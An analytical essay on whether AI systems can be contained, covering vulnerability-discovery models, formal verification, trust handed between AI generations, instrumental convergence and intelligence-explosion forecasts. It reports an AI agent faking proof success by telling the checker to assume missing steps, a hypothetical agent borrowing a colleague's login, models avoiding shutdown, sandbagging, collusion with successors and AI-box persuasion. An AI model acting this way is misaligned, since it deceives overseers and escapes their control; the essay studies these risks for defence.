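If defenders fix every flaw they find, the number of usable flaws peaks at 75, then falls to three when each side finds 99 percent of the flaws. If they fix only a tenth, the number keeps rising as tools improve and reaches about 268 at 99 percent. When defenders fix a fraction f of the flaws they find, the number peaks once each side finds a share 1/(2f) of all flaws. If f is below one half, that share is greater than 1, so the peak is never reached and better tools on both sides never benefit defenders. The fraction fixed depends on staff, testing and whether customers install updates, as projects such as Firefox and Anthropic's Project Glasswing have found.

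Three usable flaws are still too many if one is enough to get in. To bring the expected number below one, both sides would have to find about 99.7 percent of the flaws. But attackers often need several flaws at once to get through layers of protection. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days, for example.

For simplicity, the model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that their discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. In the extreme case where both sides find exactly the same half of the flaws, defenders who fix those leave attackers with none, instead of 75. New flaws favour attackers, and AI now writes new code very quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe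 expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, faster than new ones appear.

The example also assumes that both sides have equally good tools. If attackers instead find 99 percent of the flaws and defenders find and fix 90 percent, about 30 stay usable, ten times as many as when the sides are equal. In this model, that increase is the effect of the lead that Kokotajlo worries about.

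Some contests never come to favour the defender. If a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles in a fixed ratio, more missiles get through as both numbers grow, because each interceptor can miss and too many would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left for later work both attacks that use diseases and attacks that trick people into giving access. Buterin's filters and lamps could plausibly cover the ways an airborne disease spreads, because the number of buildings is limited. Defending against persuasion looks less promising, because nobody has a finite list of the ways to mislead a person or can permanently protect a person against them.

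### Software that comes with a proof

*Formal verification* can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, which even the most thorough search for flaws cannot do. An engineer writes a *specification*, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. Someone then proves that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A separate program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects the proof if any is invalid.

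Until recently, proving software correct was too expensive for almost everyone. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, the core of a high-security operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about half a day per line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. AI suits the job unusually well because its mistakes in a proof are harmless. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the AI tries again.

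By 2026, AI had greatly reduced the labour needed to write proofs. *SafeJIT* (Ebner 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine, the part of a web browser that runs code from web pages. Such an engine is a good test for containment because it has to run code that an attacker may have written and still keep that code from taking over the machine. All the attacks on the Chrome browser caught in the wild between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in the part that displays web pages, and most of those exploited the JavaScript engine. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the engine in *SafeJIT* and proved that it never crashes or touches memory it shouldn't, whatever code it runs. The work took four weeks and produced 6,500 lines of program and 485,000 lines of proof. At seL4's rate, it would have taken one person about 15 years.

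That comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the seL4 project proved that its code works correctly, whereas Ebner proved only that the engine is safe, so the engine may still give wrong answers. Browser makers' engines are also far larger and support much more of the language.

Other projects report similar savings. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and a messaging client. One encryption component took about six hours of supervision, while a comparable one had taken a junior developer six weeks. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but bases this on that single comparison. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes an AI translation of 1,276 statements from a textbook on program logic, with a proof that each translation was faithful. The project took about two days of human effort, and the company estimates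 that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 years. The AI completed 97 percent of the translations without help, and the rest after people had solved six especially hard ones.

Part of the savings at Theorem Labs came from having people review one general definition of a faithful translation, after which a program generated the specification for each statement. Human effort did not have to grow with the amount of code. This works for tasks such as translating or speeding up a program, where the old version defines what the new one should do, but it does not help anyone decide what a wholly new system should do.

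Software proofs no longer require specialised AI either. *RAIN* (2026) presents an agent built for such proofs, but reports that general-purpose coding agents also did very well on the same benchmark, though at higher cost. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) applied an almost fully automatic process to three existing programs. The process produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

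A guarantee covers only what somebody proved. One example is an AI-written version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it always gives back the original, for anything under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI then attacked the program for a weekend with more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs every program written in Lean, the language of the proof. It also found a way to crash an unverified part of the library.

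Philipp's project had defects of a different kind. Its agents satisfied all 49,280 proof requirements, but one program combined the ingredients of an encryption key in the wrong order. The program seemed to work until it had to exchange a message with somebody else's software. The proof was valid, but the specification didn't include the order. The proofs also didn't cover whether a program leaks secrets through the time it takes to run, or whether the compiler translated the code correctly. Faulty chips and employees who hand over their passwords are even further outside the proofs' scope.

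AI agents may also cheat. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete a proof, it inserted an instruction for the checker to assume the missing step, then reported success. After Philipp banned this trick, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. Human review caught both tricks. An agent that writes both a program and its tests can also build the same wrong assumption into both, so Philipp used outside software as a check.

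Proofs are useful for containment mainly because people don't have to trust whoever wrote them. Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that only the core of the proof checker has to be trustworthy. That core is a few thousand lines, which people can read in full, and it should come from someone other than the maker of the AI. A hostile AI's proof that a containment system has no security flaws is as good as a friendly AI's, provided that people understand the specification.

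Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, rejects even this. Ruthenis expects a superintelligence to exploit bugs in the proof checker, or to write proofs of statements that people misread. The memory error in Lean's supporting software suggests that bugs near the checker are possible. Using several checkers makes bugs harder to exploit, because a false proof would have to pass all of them, and Lean (2026) lists three independent versions of its core besides the original. But every checker would accept a valid proof of a statement that people had misread, so misreading is harder to fix.

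Institutions also have to use the verified software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three barriers: missing tools, cost, and the chance that nobody adopts the result. AI helps most with cost, but slow adoption would still delay this defence.

### Trust passed from one generation to the next

People cannot fully specify what they need from a defender. An AI that watches other systems for suspicious behaviour, or decides which of a thousand flaws to fix first, has to exercise judgement that its operators can trust. The argument for a self-extending period holds that AI can also provide grounds for this trust. People thoroughly check one generation of AI while it is simple enough to check. That generation then tests and monitors the next one and secures the computers the new AI runs on. Once people have good grounds to trust the new generation, it does the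 same for its successor. No generation has to judge a system far more capable than itself, and each raises the containment limit before a more capable one arrives.

The weak point is the handover. Let q be the probability that a handover fails, meaning that people come to trust a system that they shouldn't. If q is the same every time and the failures are independent, trust survives n handovers with probability:

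(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 5 percent, the chance of getting through ten handovers is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If a new generation arrives every six months, ten handovers take five years. If AI research sped up until a new generation arrived every month, they would take ten months, and the risk per year would rise even though the risk per handover stayed the same.

The outlook is much better if handovers become safer. If the failure rate starts at 5 percent and halves each time, the chance of survival levels off near 90 percent, however many handovers follow. The table includes a slower improvement that isn't enough, in which the rate is 5 percent at the first handover, half of that at the second, a third at the third, and so on.

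| Handovers | Rate stays at 5% | Rate is 5% divided by the handover's number | Rate halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 77% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 69% | 90% |

The exact condition is that the failure rates of all future handovers add up to a finite total. The halving rates meet it, since 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on comes to 10 percent. The rates in the middle column add up without limit, so trust eventually fails, although the chance of survival stays above one half for more than half a million handovers. In practice, AI's ability to check its successors has to improve faster than those successors become harder to check. A more capable checker isn't enough by itself, because the system it checks is more capable too.

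The condition would be hard to verify. Even if 26 percent of handovers failed, ten in a row would succeed about one time in 20, so ten successes could not rule out a dangerously high failure rate. People might also count a failed handover as a success, because a system that had deceived its checkers would look trustworthy.

The calculation also assumes that the risk at each handover is independent, but developers train successive generations with similar methods and on overlapping data. The commenter abramdemski pointed out that rival companies' systems might all go wrong in the same way, and the point applies at least as strongly to successive models from one company. Shared errors can make survival more likely. If every failure had a single cause that was either present from the start or absent, the chance of surviving ten handovers would be 95 percent, not 60. But shared errors also make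 extra checks less valuable. Two independent checkers that each miss 10 percent of dangerous systems would together miss 1 percent, but two with the same blind spot would still miss 10 percent. Shared errors could also keep the failure rate from falling, because a later generation with the same blind spot would be no better at finding the flaw, however capable it was in other ways.

AIs may also pass errors on to their successors. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, StanislavKrym, suggested that an earlier AI might collude with its successor, or align the successor to its own ideas instead of its developers'. One bad handover could then corrupt every later one, and each generation would vouch for the next.

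Some checks do not depend on the chain. Developers can compare an AI's advice with that of human experts, as Davidson proposed, or use a checker from another company with a different training history. The core of a proof checker can also stay the same across generations, so a corrupted generation cannot get a bad proof accepted by vouching for it. This protection covers only software that people can specify. Nobody has managed to write a specification for an AI system that does not deceive its operators, so judging whether a system is deceptive still depends on the handovers.

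## The case that AI systems will not try to escape

An AI system's ability to deceive its checkers matters much less if it has nothing to hide. Even weak safeguards could contain a very capable system for a long time if it never tried to get past them.

People who expect AI systems to stay put may be making any of three claims:

- *AI systems have no lasting goals of their own.* They do a job, and when it is over they want nothing.
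- *They have goals, but not ones that favour escape.* Whatever they want, they can get it within their bounds.
- *They would escape only in rare circumstances.* Nearly every copy stays put in nearly every situation.

Any of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. Developers may build systems that pursue goals for weeks, a goal that looks harmless may make escape useful, and rare circumstances come up often when millions of copies are running.

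### Systems without lasting goals

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why an intelligent system must have desires. Most technology works without wanting anything, and software that manages money or directs air traffic might too. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, none of them an agent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of such arguments, accepts that this is possible but notes that there may still be pressures to build agents.

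The main pressure to build AI systems that pursue lasting objectives is commercial. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that a language model is not much of an agent by itself, but becomes one when developers add a program that lets it plan, act and revise the plan. Such a system can replace human labour. To finish the day-long tasks that the best agents can now manage, it has to keep the same objective through many setbacks. The objective may come from the user and end with the task, but tasks are getting longer, so that limit is less reassuring each year.

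### Belrose and Pope on control

If AI systems do have goals, developers may be able to choose them. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued this in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, where they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. They think an AI is much easier to control than a person.

One reason to expect that AI systems will not try to escape is that developers can read and change every number in the network, which no employer can do with an employee's brain. Training also shapes an AI more directly than upbringing shapes a person. After each batch of examples, the training program works out how much every connection in the network contributed to the result, then adjusts each one slightly to make rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely. A person can hide a wish for years while behaving perfectly, but Belrose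 and Pope expect training to gradually remove an AI's secret plan, because the parts of the network that hold the plan could be doing something more useful. Finally, developers can test copies of a system in as many situations as they like, restoring it to its original state after each one.

Belrose and Pope argue that jailbreaks, in which users talk a model into ignoring its developer's rules, don't make AI uncontrollable, because the user is still controlling the model. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't show that AI can be contained, which requires the operator's bounds to hold no matter who gives the instructions.

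Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. Soares thinks researchers could probably work this out eventually but are making slow progress. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that even an easy technical solution would leave serious danger, because competition and failures of coordination could still lead to a takeover, for example if a company in a hurry did not use the solution.

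The argument about training also has a gap, because training erodes a secret plan only if the plan doesn't help the system earn rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the opposite case, in which seeking power often leads to outcomes that developers reward. An agent that takes computing power it wasn't given may finish more tasks, and training would then strengthen the habit. If graders penalise this whenever they notice it, the agent may learn to do it where they aren't looking.

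### Drives that came from evolution

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the psychologist Steven Pinker think that people confuse intelligence with ambition. Animals that fought to survive and to dominate others left more offspring, so evolution gave humans those drives as well as intelligence. Nobody breeds AI systems this way, so a system trained to write software could become extremely intelligent without acquiring any drive to survive or dominate.

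The argument from evolution is a good answer to anyone who thinks ambition comes automatically with intelligence. It is less convincing for language models, which learn from human writing. That writing is full of people who want to survive, be free and get ahead, so a model could pick up the drives that evolution gave humans. Later training may remove those drives, but then the reassurance comes from the training and has little to do with evolution.

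An AI system might also have a reason to survive even if it has no drive to do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

### Instrumental convergence

Russell's robot illustrates *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means. Stephen Omohundro listed several such "basic drives" in 2008. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates them as self-improvement, keeping one's goals intact, self-protection, acquiring resources and behaving economically, and treats them as tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of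 pi could use more computers, and might see people as a threat to its work. Bostrom adds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so an intelligent system can't be assumed to have kind goals.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised part of this argument by modelling an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes one of their examples, in which the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. The agent can make further moves from either room, but not after shutting down. Turner and colleagues proved that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer, so most such agents avoid shutdown.

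In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and gives each a different score. There are 24 ways to assign the four scores, and shutdown gets the highest in six of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in three quarters of cases. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would do so in 99 percent. The agent avoids shutdown because most ways of assigning the scores rank some other state highest, not because it has a drive to survive.

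### What the theorems leave out

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the usefulness of power predicts much about what AI systems will do. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that AI systems would seek it, and that they would seek so much that humanity would permanently lose control. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that instrumental convergence scenarios assume a mind with one overriding goal, whereas any intelligence needs many values to cope with an unpredictable world.

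Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the states it can reach. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. In the simplified example, there are 97 sheep-counting states and three others, so the agent would choose Dreamland 97 percent of the time. If counting states predicts behaviour, designers can easily contain the agent this way. A clever agent might instead see that Dreamland is shutdown under another name, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

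Real goals are also not drawn at random from all possible goals. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her, and listing more crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects training to give AI systems similarly stable values. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model could identify the right answer, but a system can identify what people consider right without being guided by it.

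Most of Thorstad's case concerns catastrophe, but a much smaller act can break containment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, partly because it may care a little about the people in them. Such states still spy on one another, and an AI system with no interest in ruling the world might similarly take a password.

Gallow disputes a different step, the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but trying to become one isn't worth the effort and the likely failure. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random, and asks what she would choose. Between any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they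 are, or lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. Sia might even prefer Russian roulette to a safe option, if surviving each round gave her further choices and the safe option ended the game.

For containment, though, this is cold comfort. If Sia could only stay within her bounds or leave them, she would be as likely to prefer leaving as staying. Gallow also proves that, with *n* options, the chance of her choosing any given one is at least:

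1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

That is 25 percent with three options and about 0.2 percent with ten. Gallow has shown that random desires don't push towards escape as strongly as Bostrom thought, but an AI with random desires would still be unsafe. Operators need the desires to be far from random, so safety still depends on training. Gallow also assumes that knowing how much Sia likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she likes others. Many real goals have more structure than that. Someone who wants paperclips will usually prefer a thousand to ten, and so has a reason to get more wire.

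*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It treats the possibility that people will override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. But it concedes that you can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. If we represent our ignorance of an AI's goals by treating them as randomly chosen, power does help with most of them. But without knowing the agent's goal, we often can't tell which of two options, such as a laboratory and a large sum of money, gives it more power. The prediction that an AI will seek power is more useful when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent with that could achieve almost anything the other options allow. A well-contained system has no such option, so Tarsney's result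 gives operators the least reason to worry while their safeguards are strong, and more as the system approaches the containment limit.

### Whether an AI would protect its goals

Convergence arguments also imply that an AI will resist retraining, because an AI with new goals would stop pursuing its present ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to its goals, but an agent that has dropped a goal no longer needs the means to it, so dropping a goal never makes the agent fail to pursue a goal it still has.

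One critic replied to Southan's LessWrong post about the paper with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. The critic says she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows that her choice will prevent one. This seems right for any agent that cares about how the future turns out, and most people who worry about AI have such agents in mind. Southan answers that an agent can have a goal without caring about it in that way, and that an AI might still keep its goals for other reasons.

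The critics of convergence disagree about goal preservation. Gallow finds it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, while Southan, Ward and Semler deny it. If those three are right, developers should find it easier to retrain an AI system. But an agent can leave its bounds in the middle of a task without its goal changing, and the timing problem does not apply to that case.

### Escape as a means to finish a task

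Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving itself would only delay the delivery. An agent has little reason to escape when its task is short, though it may have plenty of reason when the task is long and difficult.

An AI agent can go outside its bounds without wanting to be free. Suppose an agent has until Friday to make a slow program run ten times faster, has used up its computing allowance, and finds a colleague's login in a shared folder. If it uses the login, it has left its bounds, but it will stop once the program is fast enough. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, interprets some well-known tests in a similar way. The models that avoided shutdown had been told to complete a task, and nothing suggested to them that shutdown was more than an interruption. This makes a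 hidden survival drive less likely, but the safeguards have to hold whether or not models have one.

A simple model shows when the temptation is greatest. Let v be how much the agent values finishing, and let p and q be its chances of finishing inside and outside its bounds. Let c be the cost it attaches to leaving, which includes any reluctance that training has given it and the risk that someone will catch it. It leaves if:

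(q − p) × v > c

If v is 100 and c is 20, an agent with a 95 percent chance of success on an easy task inside the bounds and 97 percent outside gains 2 by leaving, which is less than c, so it stays. On a hard task, with chances of 10 and 80 percent, it gains 70 by leaving, so it leaves. These numbers are invented and real agents may not calculate like this, but an agent that behaves perfectly on easy work may still break out when the work gets hard, and companies are giving agents steadily harder work.

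Operators can reduce what an agent gains by escaping if they let it ask for more computing power, or reward it for reporting that a task can't be done within the rules. They can also train it to object to rule-breaking in itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will try to prevent its own shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampers with the off switch. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to Thornley reject this assumption.

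It isn't clear that training on hard tasks makes a model more inclined to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tracked a small open model as it trained on problems with checkable answers. The share of its replies that showed power-seeking reasoning rose from 25 to 46 percent, then fell to 12 percent. But they measured written answers to 76 prompts, which may be weak evidence of how an agent would behave in the middle of a long job.

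An agent that breaks its restrictions to finish a task is easier to deal with than one that wants to be free. It has no reason to wait years for its operators to relax, clearer instructions may stop it, and it may need only one login to finish the task. But an agent can behave this way without any unusual flaw in its values, because an ordinary wish to succeed is enough, and developers deliberately train that into every agent.

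### One exception among many copies

Even AI systems that very rarely try to escape will sometimes try. Suppose agents do ten million tasks a day and try to escape on one in a million, or ten times a day. If safeguards stop 99 percent of these attempts, one succeeds about every ten days. Making attempts a hundred times rarer would stretch this to about 1,000 days, and so would safeguards that let through a hundredth as many. The effects of rarer attempts and stronger safeguards therefore multiply, and operators who relax one because the other seems good lose much of the benefit.

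In practice, the attempts would come in clusters. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one kind of task leads one copy to try to escape, it will probably lead the others to try too. Dozens of attempts might come on the day a company first assigns such work. Shared weights also help developers, because retraining the model after one failure corrects every copy.

Testing can find rare exceptions too, as Belrose and Pope say, but it takes many runs. To be 95 percent sure that an agent tries to escape less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million runs with no attempts. That is cheap for short questions but would cost $30 million for day-long tasks at, say, $10 a run. The runs would also have to resemble real work closely enough that the model couldn't tell the difference.

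Most successful escape attempts would probably do little damage, since an agent that borrows a login and finishes its task gives its operators a warning and a chance to fix the problem. Soares is more worried about a failure after which nobody could retrain the system. A copy that obtained the model's weights and computers to run them on could start further copies that no operator was watching, and fixing the original would not change those copies.

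## The case that the period will be short

When an agent uses someone else's login, its operators learn of a weakness, but this helps only if they can fix it before much stronger systems arrive. People who expect the containable period to be short doubt that operators will have time. They think AI will soon greatly speed up AI research, and that any AI useful enough to be worth building will have ways around its safeguards.

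### The intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who had argued with Kokotajlo about the value of a six-month lead, studies the feedback loop in AI research that could lead to an intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he and Houlden model what happens after AI completely takes over AI research.

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and doubles its *software efficiency*, the amount of AI work it gets from each chip. It can now run twice as many AI researchers. But easy improvements tend to come first, so the next doubling takes more research than the last. If it takes twice as much, the larger workforce finishes it in the same time. If it takes less than twice as much, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before.

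Growth therefore speeds up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles once, so that the condition is r > 1. The time for each doubling of efficiency, as a multiple of the time for the previous one, is:

2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last one, but twice as many researchers finish it in about 80 percent as much time.

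In the earlier example, capability started six doublings below the containment limit and reached it in 22 months, at 3.6 months per doubling. If each doubling after the first is instead 20 percent shorter than the one before, the six take 13 months. The table gives the result for other values of r. It relies on the simplifying assumption that a doubling of METR's time horizon is equivalent to a doubling of software efficiency.

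| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (r) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 51 months |
| 1 | Same length | 22 months |
| 1.5 | 20% shorter | 13 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 11 months |

If each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, even an infinite number of them would fit into 18 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so Davidson and Houlden's model includes the distance to the limits of software. It also includes the waste when many researchers work in parallel.

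Shrinking doubling times shorten the longest estimates the most. When both rates were constant, safeguards that improved nine-tenths as fast as capability gave a containable period of 18 years. If the safeguards keep improving at that same rate while capability accelerates as above, the period lasts about 16 months. It is barely longer if the safeguards start out improving exactly as fast as capability, even though the gap would never close if both rates stayed constant.

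Safeguards run by AI might speed up too, but those that depend on people probably wouldn't. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade while human decisions and institutions got no faster. At ten times the pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

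### Whether a shortage of chips would slow the loop

Researchers also need experiments, which use a great deal of computing power. Suppose a project is two-thirds thinking and coding and one-third waiting for experiments to run. AI that did the thinking and coding ten times as fast would finish the project 2.5 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would finish it only three times as fast.

A threefold cap would hardly lengthen the period in the six-doublings example, however, because progress reaches that speed only as the gap closes, when the sixth doubling takes 1.2 months, a third as long as the first. A cap of 1.5 times today's pace would extend the period from 13 months to 16, and preventing any acceleration would extend it only to the original 22. A shortage of chips adds many years only if the gap is much larger than six doublings or the shortage slows progress below today's rate.

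It is also unclear how severe the shortage is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model, labour replaced computing power easily, so AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on the same chips. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, extra labour achieved almost nothing without more chips. Which result holds depends on which experiments researchers need.

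Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks newer evidence counts against the most extreme view of the shortage of computing power. The pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, which METR attributes mostly to AI, while growth in its training compute did not speed up. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some useful algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case a company with a fixed stock of chips would never find them. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but thinks "it could still go either way".

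Data and human labour could also be bottlenecks, besides chips, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI can help research. It can do more work with the same computing power, or it can take over tasks that only people could do before. The first kind of improvement isn't enough by itself, because research tasks depend on one another. A company with unlimited AI programmers will still have to wait for its staff if the staff are the only ones who can choose good experiments.

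Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and concluded that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Diminishing returns make an explosion less likely by lowering r, but the loop still accelerates if r stays above 1.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding because answers there are easy to check, and that these gains may not carry over to most other jobs. That would be a good reason to expect slower economic change, but it is less reassuring about containment, because safeguards are largely software. Hanson acknowledges that one AI far ahead of the others in military and security coding could upset the balance of power,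 but he sees much less danger if many companies sell similar abilities.

### Why a useful AI is hard to seal off

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that containment would fail against a superintelligence however slowly it arrived. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the book's online material, argues that developers could make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but that it then couldn't cure cancer or invent anything. To be worth building, an AI has to affect the world, and it can use the same channel to do harm.

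They imagine an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice. For it to give humanity technology that no human could have devised, Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't understand. The AI can then, in effect, act in the world through her without tricking her into letting it out, although Yudkowsky thinks a clever enough AI could do that too. He once won a bet that he could persuade another person to release him while he played the part of an AI in a private chat.

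Yudkowsky and Soares add that the dilemma now has little practical relevance. Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet, let it run code and plan to give it access to people's email, because this is profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares think a company that strictly isolated its AI would lose to a less careful one.

One reply is that people can sometimes check an AI's work without understanding how the AI produced it. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case, but most inventions have no such test. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why, but trials take years and could miss a harm designed to appear later.

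Another reply is that usefulness comes in degrees. Narayanan and Kapoor's supplier-payment style of control, with narrow permissions and reversible actions, gives up some of an AI's value but keeps much of the rest. Skilled people can still review most of what current systems produce, so operators can let output through and monitor it. Review gets harder as the work moves beyond human understanding, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Their dilemma is a good argument that containment has a limit, but it doesn't show how far away that limit is.

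### Safeguards that have to work the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to relying on experience. Developers can safely test safeguards only on systems too weak to cause a permanent disaster if the safeguards fail. The safeguards then have to work the first time they face a system strong enough to cause one. Similarly, a bank that has faced only amateur burglars doesn't know whether its vault would stop professionals, and it could lose everything the first time they try.

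Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, make a similar point about alignment in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so advanced that people could not recover from a failure, and they note that developers have not solved much easier ones. Users could still talk leading models into breaking their rules, and models lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts.

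The usual answer is that each AI system is only somewhat stronger than the last, and its small escapes show which safeguards need work before the next one arrives. This works less well when the steps are larger. If testing and repairing a safeguard takes three months, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold in the meantime at today's rate. If it doubled every 1.2 months instead, it would grow nearly sixfold, and operators would be using safeguards tested on a much weaker system.

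Gradual steps also help less against a system that hides its intentions, because it would look safe until it could overcome its safeguards. Operators can tell a model to attack those safeguards instead of waiting for it to misbehave, but a deceptive model might deliberately underperform.

In a November conversation published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about how much the behavior of current AI systems reveals about later systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people. Most current systems behave fairly well, but anyone who accepts the one-chance argument would learn little from this, because today's systems could not take over even if they tried.

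### Forecasts in late 2026

On November 10, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

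The forecast relies most on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, from which the forecasters calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of occurring by November. They then extrapolated several trends. Their main model, restricted to runs that match the new estimate, gives a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. An extrapolation from workers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

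These methods agree fairly well, but several depend on information from one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasting group's dates have also moved in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034 at the end of 2025. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter.

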